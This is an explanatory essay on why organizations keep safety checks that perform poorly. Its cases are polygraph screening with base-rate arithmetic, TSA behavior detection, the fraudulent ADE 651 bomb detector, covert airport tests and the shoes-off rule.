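# Why Organizations Adopt Safety Checks That Evidence Says Do Not Work

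## What it means for a safety check not to work

A safety check is any procedure for finding out whether a person, object, document or system is dangerous or dishonest, or breaks a rule. Examples include behavior screening at airports, lie detector tests for government staff, software meant to recognize AI-written essays, and the audits and tests that AI companies now face. Some of these checks do badly when researchers test them, but organizations often keep them.

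The polygraph, or lie detector, is a well-documented case. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) concluded that the test was not accurate enough for US federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. The Department of Defense reported 11,566 polygraph tests to Congress in 2002. The comparable figure for 2011 was 24,206, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group.

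Federal agencies still use polygraphs. In the spring of 2025, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense used them to look for staff who had talked to reporters, according to Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025). That October, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a draft plan, not yet approved, for random polygraph tests at the Pentagon. By early September 2026, Pentagon investigators had tested about 50 members of the military's Joint Staff within a month, according to Deccan Chronicle's *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Those tested included some of the military's highest-ranking officials, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*.

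The Department of Energy, whose laboratories were the Council's main concern, did later cut back its polygraph testing. It stopped testing its general workforce without specific cause but kept the polygraph for certain high-risk posts, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*.

### Detection rates, false positives and base rates

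Two rates describe how well a check performs. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of real problems that the check flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The probability that a flagged case is a real problem depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common the problem is among the cases checked.

Many checks produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to count as a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more of the guilty but also flags more of the innocent, and raising it does the reverse. Only a more accurate check reduces both kinds of error at once.

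The National Research Council worked through an example with 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is better than the Council thought a real screening program could achieve. The table shows the results for a "suspicious" threshold, set to catch most spies, and a "friendly" one, set to flag few people.

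| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |

At the suspicious threshold, the polygraph flags 80 percent of the 10 spies, or 8 people, and 16 percent of the 9,990 innocent employees, or 1,598 people. Someone who fails has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy, and investigators cannot tell from the polygraph charts which of the 1,606 to worry about. The friendly threshold reduces the number who fail to 41, but it leaves 8 of the 10 spies in their jobs.

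The friendly version also classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly. But passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9 percent correctly, which is a good reason to distrust a single accuracy figure.

A pass is also weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. The chance that a given employee is a spy is 1 in 1,000 before the test and 8 in 9,959, or about 1 in 1,245, after a pass at the friendly threshold. Yet when the Council talked to polygraph and counterintelligence officials, it found a widespread belief that a person who passes is "cleared". Agencies also seem to prefer friendly thresholds, since only 290 of the 8,784 counterintelligence examinations that the Department of Defense reported in 2001, about 3 percent, led to a significant response or substantive information.

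The test works poorly for screening mainly because so few of the people screened are guilty. If 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, took the same test with the same error rates, about 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones would fail at the suspicious threshold. About 83 percent of those who failed would therefore be guilty. A polygraph could be of some use to a detective with a short list of suspects even if it is useless for screening a workforce.

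A leak hunt falls somewhere between general screening and a test about a specific incident. The examiner can ask about a particular disclosure, and the Council had more confidence in tests of that kind than in general screening. But if exactly one of 50 people tested were the leaker, the suspicious threshold would flag about eight innocent colleagues and miss the leaker one time in five. The Joint Staff tests of 2026 therefore differ somewhat from the use that the Council rejected, but treating a failed test as proof would be the same mistake.

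### Five meanings of "does not work"

A working product is hard to define. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and finds problems with each. "Fit for its intended use" fails when the intended use is impossible. "Does what the vendor claims" fails when the vendor's specification would not solve the buyer's problem. "Meets expectations" is too broad, because nearly any complaint would count as a failure. The paper instead classifies failures by cause, using 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. For safety checks, it helps to ask what people know about the failure as well as what caused it. "Does not work" then has at least five meanings.

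A safety check may be said not to work because researchers tested it, or the ability it depends on, and found it no better than chance. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), a report from the US Congress's audit office, cited reviews of more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception from behavior no better, or only slightly better, than by guessing. This weakens the case for any airport program that relies on that skill. Some tasks may be impossible for any check. Raji and colleagues include inferring criminality from a person's appearance among these tasks, because appearance has no plausible connection to criminality. Organizations sometimes adopt a check even after it performs badly in a trial. New York's transit authority, the MTA, went ahead with a facial recognition program after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 percent.

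A safety check may also be untested. GAO found that the Transportation Security Administration began deploying behavior screening at US airports in fiscal year 2007 without validating its scientific basis, and had spent about $900 million on it by late 2013. Outside reviewers can also overlook a lack of testing. Raji and colleagues observe that audits of AI hiring tools concentrate on whether protected groups pass at comparable rates and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the tool's predictions. A tool that picked candidates at random could therefore pass such an audit.

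Other checks work in the laboratory but fail in use. The National Research Council found that the polygraph's median accuracy index across 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86, well above chance. But most polygraph studies used mock crimes, in which participants lied about one recent, clearly defined event and had very little at stake. A screening examiner asks something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?", and an honest employee may not be sure of the answer. The Council declined to apply the laboratory results to screening and judged that accuracy there was almost certainly lower.

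A safety check's failures are sometimes obvious in use. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off a system that kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Staff notice false alarms because they interrupt the school day, but a missed weapon may never be discovered. A check that flags almost nothing can therefore run for years without complaints, even if it misses almost everything it should catch.

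A check can also stop working once people adapt to it. Conscious mental or physical effort can alter every bodily signal that the polygraph records, and the Council found that some countermeasures apparently succeed under some laboratory conditions. Nobody knows how well they work against an experienced examiner. Spies may have the strongest reason to practice and a government to train them, so an accuracy figure from untrained volunteers could be most misleading about the people an agency wants to find. Testers have to keep repeating their measurements of any check that people are determined to beat.

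Finally, a check may detect something other than the hazard. The polygraph records changes in heart rate and similar signals, which fear of being disbelieved can cause as readily as lying can. The Council cites evidence that truthful people may react in the way examiners expect of liars if they belong to a stigmatized group or others already think them guilty. Newer software has the same problem. Murray's *How to spot real value in AI* describes a talk by the Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan about software that scores job candidates from short videos. In experiments, adding a bookshelf to the background or removing a pair of glasses produced "radically different scores" for otherwise identical videos. Narayanan also said that AI cheating detectors often flag the wrong students, especially non-native speakers of English. When a check responds to a stable trait such as a person's native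 language, it repeatedly misjudges the same people, and that consistency can be mistaken for accuracy.

### Untested checks and failed checks

The common criticism "there is no evidence that it works" can mean that nobody has tested a check or that the check has done badly in good tests. An untested check might have a detection rate of 5 percent or 95 percent, so the sensible next step is to measure it. If a check has performed near chance in several sound tests, another trial is unlikely to change that conclusion, and anyone who wants to keep the check needs to justify it on other grounds.

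Measuring a detection rate can be difficult because it requires knowing which cases are real problems. Airport testers can send a hidden weapon through unannounced and see whether screeners find it, but no agency has a list of its undiscovered spies. The Council complained that field studies of the polygraph often lacked a clear, independent way to establish who had told the truth. Part of the evidence was missing because of neglect. The Council found no serious government effort to develop the science of detecting deception from bodily signals, despite the government's heavy reliance on the polygraph and decades of prominent criticism.

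Limited evidence can still support a firm conclusion. The Council called the research on the polygraph "scanty and scientifically weak", but it still rejected reliance on polygraph screening because its calculation assumed a more accurate test than it expected in the field. Even with an accuracy index of 0.90, the results were unacceptable, and any lower figure would make them worse. This argument is compatible with the belief that polygraphs catch some liars. It would not work against a check with no known ceiling on its accuracy, or against one that looks for a common problem.

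Whether a check is untested or has tested badly affects how we explain an organization's decision to use it. A buyer of an untested check may just have believed the seller's claims. An agency that keeps using a check after reading the bad results is harder to explain. It may doubt the results or want the check for some purpose other than detection.

### What else a check can do

There are at least six such purposes:

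- **Deterring people.** Someone who expects a search may leave the weapon at home, however poor the search would have been.
- **Drawing out admissions.** When a polygraph shows a significant response, the examiner asks the employee to explain it, and many people then volunteer damaging information. Defense Department tests in 2010–11 led to 3,903 admissions of misconduct, according to a department study that the Federation of American Scientists describes.
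- **Reassuring people**, whether passengers, staff or voters.
- **Settling a decision.** A teacher or manager with a score in hand can act on it and avoid a judgment that would be hard to make and harder to defend.
- **Satisfying outsiders**, such as legislators, regulators or customers. When the Department of Energy cut back its polygraph program, it refused to abolish testing altogether because abolition "cannot be reconciled" with instructions from Congress, as the Federation of American Scientists noted.
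- **Shielding the organization.** If something goes wrong, managers can point to the check they ran.

A check that fails at detection can still serve another purpose, such as deterrence, and its supporters do not always say which purpose they have in mind. In 2002 a commission led by former FBI director William Webster recommended more polygraph screening at the bureau but took no explicit position on whether the polygraph can detect deception. The National Research Council thought this position was consistent with valuing the test because it deters people and elicits admissions.

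But claims about these benefits also require evidence. The Council believed that polygraph screening probably deters some people, but it found strikingly little research on what produces or inhibits this deterrence. It also warned that confidence in the test could do harm if officials relaxed other precautions because their staff had passed.

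## Security theater: checks that reassure

The best-known explanation for why organizations adopt checks that detect little is that the checks make people feel safer. The security writer Bruce Schneier named such measures "security theater" in *Beyond Fear* (2003). The passage, reprinted in Popik's *Security Theater*, describes countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" and are "palliative at best".

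Schneier has since defined the term in two slightly different ways. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines it by purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines it by effect, as measures that leave people feeling safer but no better protected. The difference matters because a check adopted mainly to reassure people may still catch something.

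The main example in the 2007 essay is a radio-tag bracelet that a hospital put on every newborn, including the baby of Schneier's friends. An alarm would sound if anyone carried a tagged baby out of the maternity ward. Schneier counted about 233 infant abductions in the United States over 22 years. With some 4 million births a year, that is a risk of about 1 in 375,000, while the infant mortality rate was 1 in 145. Abductions had also become much rarer, mostly because of education programs at hospitals. Schneier concluded that the bracelets were mainly meant to calm parents while doctors took the baby away for tests.

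The bracelets do have a working alarm, though. In 2005 VeriChip, which sold such a system, said its system had stopped an abduction at a hospital in Charlotte, North Carolina. Shostack + Friends Blog's *No Child Left Untagged* (2005) remarked that the story read like a press release. One account from a seller is weak evidence, but bracelets adopted to reassure people may still prevent some abductions.

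### When reassurance is worth having

Schneier had often called security theater a waste. The 2007 essay argues that a little of it can make sense, and the argument rests on four premises:

1. People fear the danger more than the facts warrant.
2. The check brings their fear down toward the real level of risk, but not below it.
3. The check costs little in money, time or freedom.
4. The check does not take the place of something that works better.

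The bracelet does well on all four. Parents fear abduction more than the risk warrants, the tags are cheap, and a hospital can use them without giving up its education program. Schneier made the same case for tamper-resistant packaging on medicines, which manufacturers introduced after highly publicized poisonings in the 1980s. He also made it for the National Guard troops who stood in US airports with unloaded guns after September 11, 2001. The troops could do little about terrorism, but they may have persuaded nervous people that it was safe to fly.

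By 2009, Schneier was less favorable toward security theater. In a new essay, he used the same troops as an example of it and argued that leaders would reassure people better by showing that they were not afraid. This objection is fair even if all four premises hold, because a cheaper way to calm people might not require pretense.

The first premise, that people are more afraid than the risk warrants, is also hard to check for terrorism. A hospital can count abductions, but nobody knows how many people will try to attack an airliner next year, so it is hard to tell whether passengers are too afraid. Schneier believed that terrorism is far rarer than most people think. Even so, he concluded in his 2007 essay that theater is usually not worth it, and that politicians and companies typically use it to avoid the work of making people safer.

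Another weakness of the defense is that an organization relying on reassurance alone has a reason to avoid testing its check, or to keep the results to itself. Schneier's *The Feeling and Reality of Security* describes two ways to make people feel more secure: make them safer and hope that they notice, or leave them no safer and hope that they don't. The second way stops working if test results show people that they are no safer.

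### Rare attacks and missing feedback

According to Schneier, people notice that a check does not work when they have seen enough good and bad outcomes to draw a conclusion and strong emotion does not get in the way. Airport security meets neither condition well.

If attackers try to get through a checkpoint at random times, on average once every ten years, the chance that none will come in a given five-year period is about 61 percent. If none comes, a perfect check and a useless one produce the same record of no attackers caught and no attacks. At one attempt per century, the chance of five years without an attempt rises to about 95 percent. The head of a security agency could easily serve a full term without learning from experience whether the check works.

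Officials can still treat years without an attack as a success, because the check might have scared attackers away. But there would also have been no attacks if nobody had planned one.

A check can also produce many catches that have little to do with its purpose. Officers who search enough people will find drugs and outstanding warrants, no matter how they choose whom to search. According to GAO, JASON, a group that advises the US government on science, objected in 2008 that supporters of behavior detection wrongly treated success in finding drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as success in finding terrorists. A fairer test is whether the check finds dangerous people more often than a random search would.

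### Behavior screening at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) piloted its behavior screening program, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004. The pilot tested only whether airports could operate the program, not whether it worked. By fiscal year 2012, about 3,000 officers were screening passengers under SPOT at 176 airports. Annual spending rose from about $21 million in fiscal year 2007 to about $200 million from 2010 onward.

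Officers worked in pairs and watched each passenger in line, usually for less than 30 seconds. They gave points for any of 94 listed signs of stress, fear or deception. A passenger with enough points got a pat-down, a bag search and a casual interview, which took 13 minutes on average. If the score rose further, or a search turned up something like a forged document, the officers called the police.

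The program could work only if people could read intentions from behavior. The research reviews that GAO consulted found that people spot deception with 54 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One of the reviews found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than anyone else. Of the 25 SPOT officers whom GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret some of the behavioral signs differently. Officers picked out anywhere from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours of work.

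In April 2011, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, published a study that appeared to show that the program worked. It compared SPOT with random selection at 43 airports. SPOT was 4 to 52 times as likely to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured.

GAO found serious problems with this comparison. Officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. Random passengers also started with few or no points, while SPOT passengers already had enough for a search. Because both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, the random group met the police far less often and had fewer chances to be arrested. The selection was also not very random, since officers at one airport called out whatever numbers came into their heads.

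GAO also reanalyzed the data on individual signs. The department's study had linked 14 of 41 signs to high-risk outcomes such as an arrest or a forged document. GAO linked 18 signs to such outcomes, but found 20 that were more common among passengers without those outcomes. Because GAO considered the underlying data too unreliable for this kind of analysis, the result is stronger evidence against the study than against the signs.

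Without good measures of effectiveness, TSA used arrests and police referrals to help track the program. At 49 airports over two years, officers selected about 61,000 passengers and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6 percent of the passengers selected. The reasons for arrest in TSA's database included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. Officials said the air marshal service had passed on 50 to 60 SPOT referrals for investigation of possible links to terrorism, but TSA rarely, if ever, heard what the investigators found. TSA could report arrests, but it could not tell how many dangerous people its officers had missed.

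DHS rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding, arguing that the published research did not reflect conditions at an airport, that unpublished research supported behavior detection, and that removing one layer of security might weaken the others. DHS also said that SPOT looked for fear and stress and did not try to identify liars or terrorists specifically. But according to TSA's strategic plan, behavior detection "must be dedicated to finding individuals with the intent to do harm".

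The point about airport conditions has some merit, because a volunteer who lies in an experiment is very different from someone carrying a bomb. GAO replied that the research included high-stakes situations, such as a police interview with an accused murderer. The department also had years to produce better evidence. By 2017 TSA had cut its list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO found that 137 of the sources were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources provided valid evidence, and they supported 8 of the 36 signs.

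Congress had already withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget in March 2015 until the agency reported on its evidence. TSA ended SPOT as a separate program in fiscal year 2017 and moved about 2,660 staff to ordinary screening, according to GAO. But in August 2017 the agency began training its ordinary screeners to use the shorter list, HSToday reported, and in 2019 GAO noted that screeners could still refer passengers who showed signs of stress, fear or deception.

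Reassurance does not explain SPOT very well, because its officers watched most passengers for a few seconds and many travelers probably never knew the program existed. A lack of feedback explains more, at least until GAO criticized the program in 2010. After that, TSA knew it lacked evidence but kept the program going for about seven more years.

### The ADE 651 bomb detector

A useless check lasted a long time in Iraq, where attacks were common, so the rarity of attacks cannot fully explain why such checks last.

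James McCormick, a British businessman, sold Iraq and other countries the ADE 651, a wand with a pistol grip and an antenna that was supposed to swing toward hidden explosives. Al-Monitor's *Fake bomb detectors still endanger Iraqis* (2015) reports that the Iraqi Interior Ministry imported 7,000 of them. Schneier's *The Doghouse* gives a lower figure of more than 1,500, at $16,500 to $60,000 each. *Iraq still using bogus bomb detectors* reports that the court at McCormick's trial in London heard that the design came from a novelty golf-ball finder and had no scientific means of detecting explosives.

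When the wand pointed at a car and a search found no explosives, police might blame perfume, air freshener or the driver's gold fillings. The false alarm then seemed to show that the wand was sensitive but had picked up the wrong substance. A miss was harder to trace, because a bomb that passed one checkpoint could explode somewhere else.

The court convicted McCormick of fraud in April 2013. The judge called the scheme "a callous confidence trick" and sentenced him to ten years, according to Seed Daily's *The deadly bomb detector fraud*. Iraqi police kept using the wands. A Baghdad policeman told AFP, "The device is a 100-percent failure and we know that," and added that the police could not disobey orders (*Iraq still using phony bomb detectors at checkpoints*, 2013).

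The Iraqi government promised to phase the detectors out, but five months after the verdict they were still at Baghdad checkpoints on a day when car bombs killed 55 people in the city. Al-Monitor reported that Iraqi security officials were still defending them in January 2015, and The Intercept's *This fake bomb detector is blamed for hundreds of deaths* (2015) found fake detectors still in use that November. The number of lives that proper searches would have saved is unknown.

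Reassurance does not justify the bomb detector used in Iraq. Iraqis had good reason to fear bombs, and the device was expensive and did nothing. Worst of all, Schneier noted that police normally used it instead of physical inspections, which could have found bombs. The device therefore left people less safe than they would have been without it.

Corruption probably explains much of the original purchase. According to View from LL2's *R v McCormick*, the US inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction reported that as much as $92 million of the $122 million Iraq spent on the devices went back to Iraqi officials as bribes. But bribes from McCormick are a less convincing explanation for why the devices stayed at checkpoints after he went to prison. The policeman's account suggests a simpler reason, which is that the people who knew the wand was useless had no authority to stop using it. Their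 superiors may also have been reluctant to admit they had bought useless devices, though this is harder to establish.

### Covert tests at US checkpoints

An agency can use covert tests to find out whether its screeners miss things before an attack happens. The DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, has repeatedly tested TSA this way, sending undercover investigators to try to get simulated weapons or explosives past the screeners.

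Tests that became public in 2015 found "extremely high failure rates" in TSA's use of body scanners, according to Defense Daily's *DHS IG Finds Vulnerabilities In TSA Checkpoint Screening*. The detailed results were secret. Roth, then the inspector general, told a Senate committee he hoped the days of TSA "sweeping its problems under the rug" were ending.

Another round of tests in 2017 again found weaknesses in the equipment and in how screeners worked. A source told ABC News that the failure rate was around 80 percent, International Airport Review reported. Ten years earlier, a Denver television station had reported that testers got about 90 percent of simulated weapons past checkpoint screeners at the city's airport. Schneier reproduced the story and commented that nobody was surprised.

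These results are bad, even though the percentages come from anonymous sources and the testers may have known more about the checkpoints than most attackers would. The checkpoint is not pure theater, since a one-in-five chance of being caught could deter some attackers. But the results show that passengers who feel safe because everyone has gone through a scanner are probably overestimating what it does.

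Classifying the details is reasonable because they could help an attacker, but secrecy also keeps the public from noticing a failure and makes it easier for an agency to delay repairs. In a 2019 report on TSA's own covert tests, GAO warned that the agency could not ensure "efficient and effective progress" in fixing the weaknesses the tests revealed.

Covert tests also work better for some checks than for others. A tester can carry a fake bomb but cannot easily imitate an attacker's state of mind. According to GAO, in 2017 TSA had data on the effectiveness of checkpoint screening, baggage screening and explosives-sniffing dogs, but none for behavior detection or air marshals.

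### The shoe rule

For years the standard example of security theater was the rule that airline passengers must take off their shoes. In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to set off explosives in his shoe on a flight from Paris to the United States. The U.S. government began requiring passengers to remove their shoes in 2006, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025).

Schneier objected that the rule guarded against the last attack. Terrorists who knew screeners would check their shoes could hide explosives somewhere else, and the government would have wasted its money. The rule also had a large exception. Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) reported that from 2013, passengers could keep their shoes on if they joined PreCheck, a program for prescreened travelers that costs about $78 for five years.

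Congress also banned butane lighters from planes after Reid's attempt, but that rule ended 18 years before the shoe rule. At one point screeners had to confiscate 30,000 lighters a day, which quadrupled the garbage TSA had to dispose of, according to Braverman (2007), in *Security theater*. Authorities found that the ban did little to make flying safer, and in 2007 they decided to lift it. "Taking lighters away is security theater," said Kip Hawley, the head of TSA, in an interview that Popik quotes.

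On July 8, 2025, Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended mandatory shoe removal at airport screening. TSA's *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025) promised more "hospitality for travelers" and shorter waits. Noem said that new technology and several layers of screening made this possible. *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening* (Ali, 2025) reported that the change took effect at every US airport, although their equipment might differ.

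The inspector general's covert testers then found a problem and alerted Noem's office in August 2025, weeks after the change, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. A classified report followed in November. In 2026, news organizations reported its conclusion that the new policy had opened a gap in screening because the equipment could not fully make up for the loss of the old rule.

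The handling of the report is an example of missing feedback. The department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. TSA, which would have to fix the problem, therefore could not discuss it with the auditors. Noem told lawmakers under oath that the department had already carried out all the recommendations. Inspector General Joseph Cuffari said in a March 4, 2026 memo that his office had received no evidence of this.

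In April, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that TSA bring back the shoe rule. But the agency was still considering relaxing other rules that September, according to *TSA considers easing some airport security rules 25 years after 9/11* (Hirasuna, 2026).

If the accounts of the audit are accurate, shoe removal helped checkpoints find things they might otherwise have missed, so it was not theater in the sense of doing nothing. Schneier's argument about attackers changing their methods could still be right, because a rule can close one gap and cause more trouble than that is worth. A covert test can show that the gap exists, but not how many attackers would use it or whether closing it justifies years of delays for everyone else. People who call a check "theater" often mean that it is not worth the trouble, but they can easily end up saying that it detects nothing. In *Why Vaccine Cards Are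 So Easily Forged*, Schneier later made a related point about pandemic controls, which were easy to cheat but which he expected to help anyway.

The blame officials risked by ending the shoes-off rule explains its survival better than any reassurance it gave travelers. Travelers had long considered it a nuisance, and ending it had considerable support from both parties, according to Raw Story's *Kristi Noem caught covering up key flaw in her own security policy*. When officials keep a useless rule, millions of passengers each lose a little time and nobody gets the blame. But if officials drop it and someone then attacks by that route, everybody will know who made the decision, even if the rule would have missed the attacker anyway. Citing a failed test, Duckworth accused Noem of a "willingness to gamble the American people's security," according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that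 TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*, and the reaction to a successful attack would have been far worse.

Adding a check also takes less evidence than removing one. TSA introduced SPOT across the country without showing that it worked, but someone who wants to remove a check has to show that nothing important will get through without it. That demand is reasonable, but meeting it requires testing the checkpoint without the check. For the shoe rule, the inspector general's warning came only after the policy had changed.

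## Lie detectors: tests that depend on being believed

Unlike an airport scanner, a polygraph may depend on being trusted, because much of its value seems to come from the belief that it can expose a lie. People who believe this may confess during the examination or avoid breaking the rules at all. Leonard Saxe, a psychologist at Brandeis University, calls this the "theater" of interrogation, according to the Washington Examiner's *What are polygraphs and why is the Trump administration using them* (2025). This theater is meant to frighten the person taking the test, while security theater is meant to calm the public.

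### What a polygraph records

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, blood pressure and pulse. According to the National Research Council, the Department of Energy's setup had one tube around the chest and another around the abdomen, plates on two fingers to measure how well the skin conducted electricity, and a blood pressure cuff around the upper arm. The employee answered yes or no while a computer recorded the signals. Each run through the questions took four to seven minutes, but a whole examination lasted about two and a half hours on average, much of it conversation.

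Some people are more nervous than others, so a racing heart means little on its own. Examiners therefore compare a person's reactions to different questions. In the widely used comparison-question test, they mix questions about the matter under investigation with comparison questions about general wrongdoing. In a burglary case, a comparison question might be "Have you ever stolen anything?" The examiner leads people to answer no and assumes that most of them are lying or at least worried about the answer. An innocent person should then react more strongly to the comparison question, and a guilty person to the question about the burglary. In another version, which the Department of Energy used for screening staff, the examiner tells people to lie in answer to the comparison questions.

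Examiners commonly score each signal on a seven-point scale, from −3 to +3, by comparing the reaction to a relevant question with the reaction to a comparison question. The score is negative if the relevant question produced the stronger reaction, positive if the comparison question did, and zero if the two were about equal. Examiners then add up the scores. With three signals and three runs through the questions, the total for one relevant question can range from −27 to +27. Thresholds set in advance determine which totals count as a "significant response" and which are inconclusive.

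These scores are less objective than they look because they depend on how much each question worries the person, which the examiner can influence. Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who studies lie detection, made this point in *The Polygraph*, a recent debate hosted by CREST, a British center for security research. He said that examiners who believe someone is guilty stress the relevant questions, which makes the person more likely to fail.

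The Center for Inquiry (2005), which promotes scientific skepticism, describes a demonstration of examiner bias. Several examiners tested the same group of employees, and each heard beforehand that a different employee might be the culprit. Every examiner found the employee named to them deceptive, cleared the others and expressed complete confidence in the result.

The more basic problem, even with a perfectly neutral examiner, is that no known bodily response occurs only when people lie. Vrij's opponent in the debate, Don Grubin, is a forensic psychiatrist who led the introduction of polygraph testing for sex offenders in the UK. He agrees that the polygraph is not a lie detector and says it picks up how much a question matters to the person answering. But a question about a murder also matters a great deal to an innocent suspect. The comparison questions are supposed to solve this problem,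 but the National Research Council called the theory behind them "quite weak".

### Known incidents and staff screening

One kind of polygraph test, the concealed information test, largely avoids the problem, but it requires a known incident. The examiner asks about a detail that only the culprit and the investigators know. For a burglary, the question might be whether the burglar came in through the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. Someone who knows the answer should react most strongly to it, while an innocent person has no reason to. If an innocent person is equally likely to react most strongly to any of the five options, the chance of reacting most strongly to the correct one on three such questions in a row is 1 in 125.

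Vrij, who is skeptical of most polygraph testing, considers the concealed information test one of the best methods of lie detection ever invented. The evidence that it is more accurate than the comparison-question test is weaker than that praise suggests. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.88 in 13 data sets on concealed information tests and 0.85 in 37 on comparison-question tests, a difference that was not statistically significant.

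An agency that screens its staff for spies cannot use a concealed information test, because it does not know whether anyone has spied, let alone the details. It has to ask about broad categories of wrongdoing. Vrij and Grubin agree that such broad questions make a test less accurate, but they disagree about why.

Vrij blames vague questions for the problems with screening tests. Grubin replies that screening questions can be very specific, such as whether a sex offender has entered a forbidden area, and that the real problem is too little data. A test about one incident might include three relevant questions, each asked three times, which gives nine readings on a single issue. A screening test that covers three issues in the same time gives only three readings on each.

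Each additional issue also adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of four questions wrongly flagged 10 percent of honest people, and the errors were independent, 34 percent of honest people would be flagged at least once. Asking fewer questions reduces this problem but makes it easier to miss an offense that nobody asked about, which is Vrij's objection to specific questions.

Screening job applicants requires another inference, because the employer wants to predict what they will do. An applicant who lies about past drug use may or may not be more likely to sell secrets ten years later. The Council found no explicit, plausible theory connecting the two.

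### How accurate is the polygraph?

In 1983 a congressional committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, to review the evidence on polygraphs. The Reagan administration was planning to test many more federal employees and to allow penalties for those who refused. The Office found some evidence that polygraphs worked in investigations of specific crimes, although results varied too much for a single accuracy figure. It found that the available research did not support using them to screen personnel.

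Twenty years later, the National Research Council reached much the same conclusion from 57 studies of tests about specific incidents. It judged that such tests could distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people not trained to beat them. Most of the relevant studies fell below the standard that the main US science agencies usually require for funding.

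The Council reported that detection rates ranged from 43 to 100 percent among the laboratory studies with a false-positive rate of about 10 percent. Seven datasets from real investigations, covering 582 tests, had a median accuracy index of 0.89, slightly higher than the laboratory figure.

The Council thought even the results from real investigations overstated the test's accuracy. Examiners often knew the evidence against a suspect beforehand. Researchers also had to rely on confessions and similar evidence to establish who had lied. Police may stop questioning a guilty suspect who passes, so the suspect never confesses and the mistake never enters the data.

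The Council's accuracy index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. Both sides of the CREST debate said the Council had reported accuracy of 80 to 90 percent, but the index does not measure the percentage of correct results. In the Council's example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees, a test with an index of 0.90 classified 84 or 99.5 percent of people correctly, depending on the threshold.

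The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, disputes the critics' conclusions. Its main evidence is *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, a 2011 report for its board by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues that combined 45 samples totaling 3,723 examinations. The Washington Examiner reported that 87 percent of decisions were correct after outliers were excluded. A later meta-analysis by Honts and co-authors, covering 138 datasets on the comparison-question test, also found a strong link between test results and the truth. The link was stronger when people were more motivated, which supports the examiners' argument that low-stakes laboratory studies may underestimate the test's accuracy.

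These findings deserve some weight, though both groups had an interest in the answer. The first report came from a professional association assessing its own methods, and the second had an author who worked for Converus, which sells a rival lie detection device. A more important limitation is that about 54 percent of the examinations in the 2011 report involved people who were lying. If the test were right 87 percent of the time for both spies and innocent employees, it would still flag about 1,300 innocent people in the Council's imaginary workforce while catching eight or nine spies. One can therefore accept the association's figure and still reject the polygraph for screening.

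Nobody has a good estimate of how accurate screening tests are in practice. In the debate, Grubin estimated their accuracy at closer to 80 than 90 percent, but conceded that the research to prove it did not exist. He instead cited more than ten years of British test records. About two-thirds of sex offenders who fail the test then disclose something that explains the result, which Grubin takes as confirmation that those results were correct.

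Vrij objected that this kind of feedback is biased. Examiners press people who fail for an explanation and treat whatever they say as proof that the test was right, but usually look no further when someone passes. The disclosures, if true, are therefore some evidence about the people who failed, but not about how many guilty people passed. An honest examiner could go an entire career seeing the test apparently succeed and very rarely seeing it fail.

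### The case for a useful bluff

Supporters of polygraph testing can accept much of this criticism and still argue that the tests are useful. Grubin quoted Richard Nixon, who said he knew nothing about how accurate polygraphs were but that "they scare the hell out of people". Thomas Mauriello, a former Defense Department examiner who has given about 1,200 tests, said in an NPR report that they work best as a way to get people to confess or disclose information. Some people confessed to him before he had attached the sensors, so the machine's readings played no part in those confessions.

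Examiners try to strengthen people's belief in the polygraph. Some use a "stimulation test", in which a person picks a playing card and then denies having picked each card in turn while the polygraph runs. The examiner then shows that the machine can identify the lie. According to the National Research Council, the main purpose is to convince people that the polygraph can detect whether they are lying. Examiners sometimes deceive people during such demonstrations.

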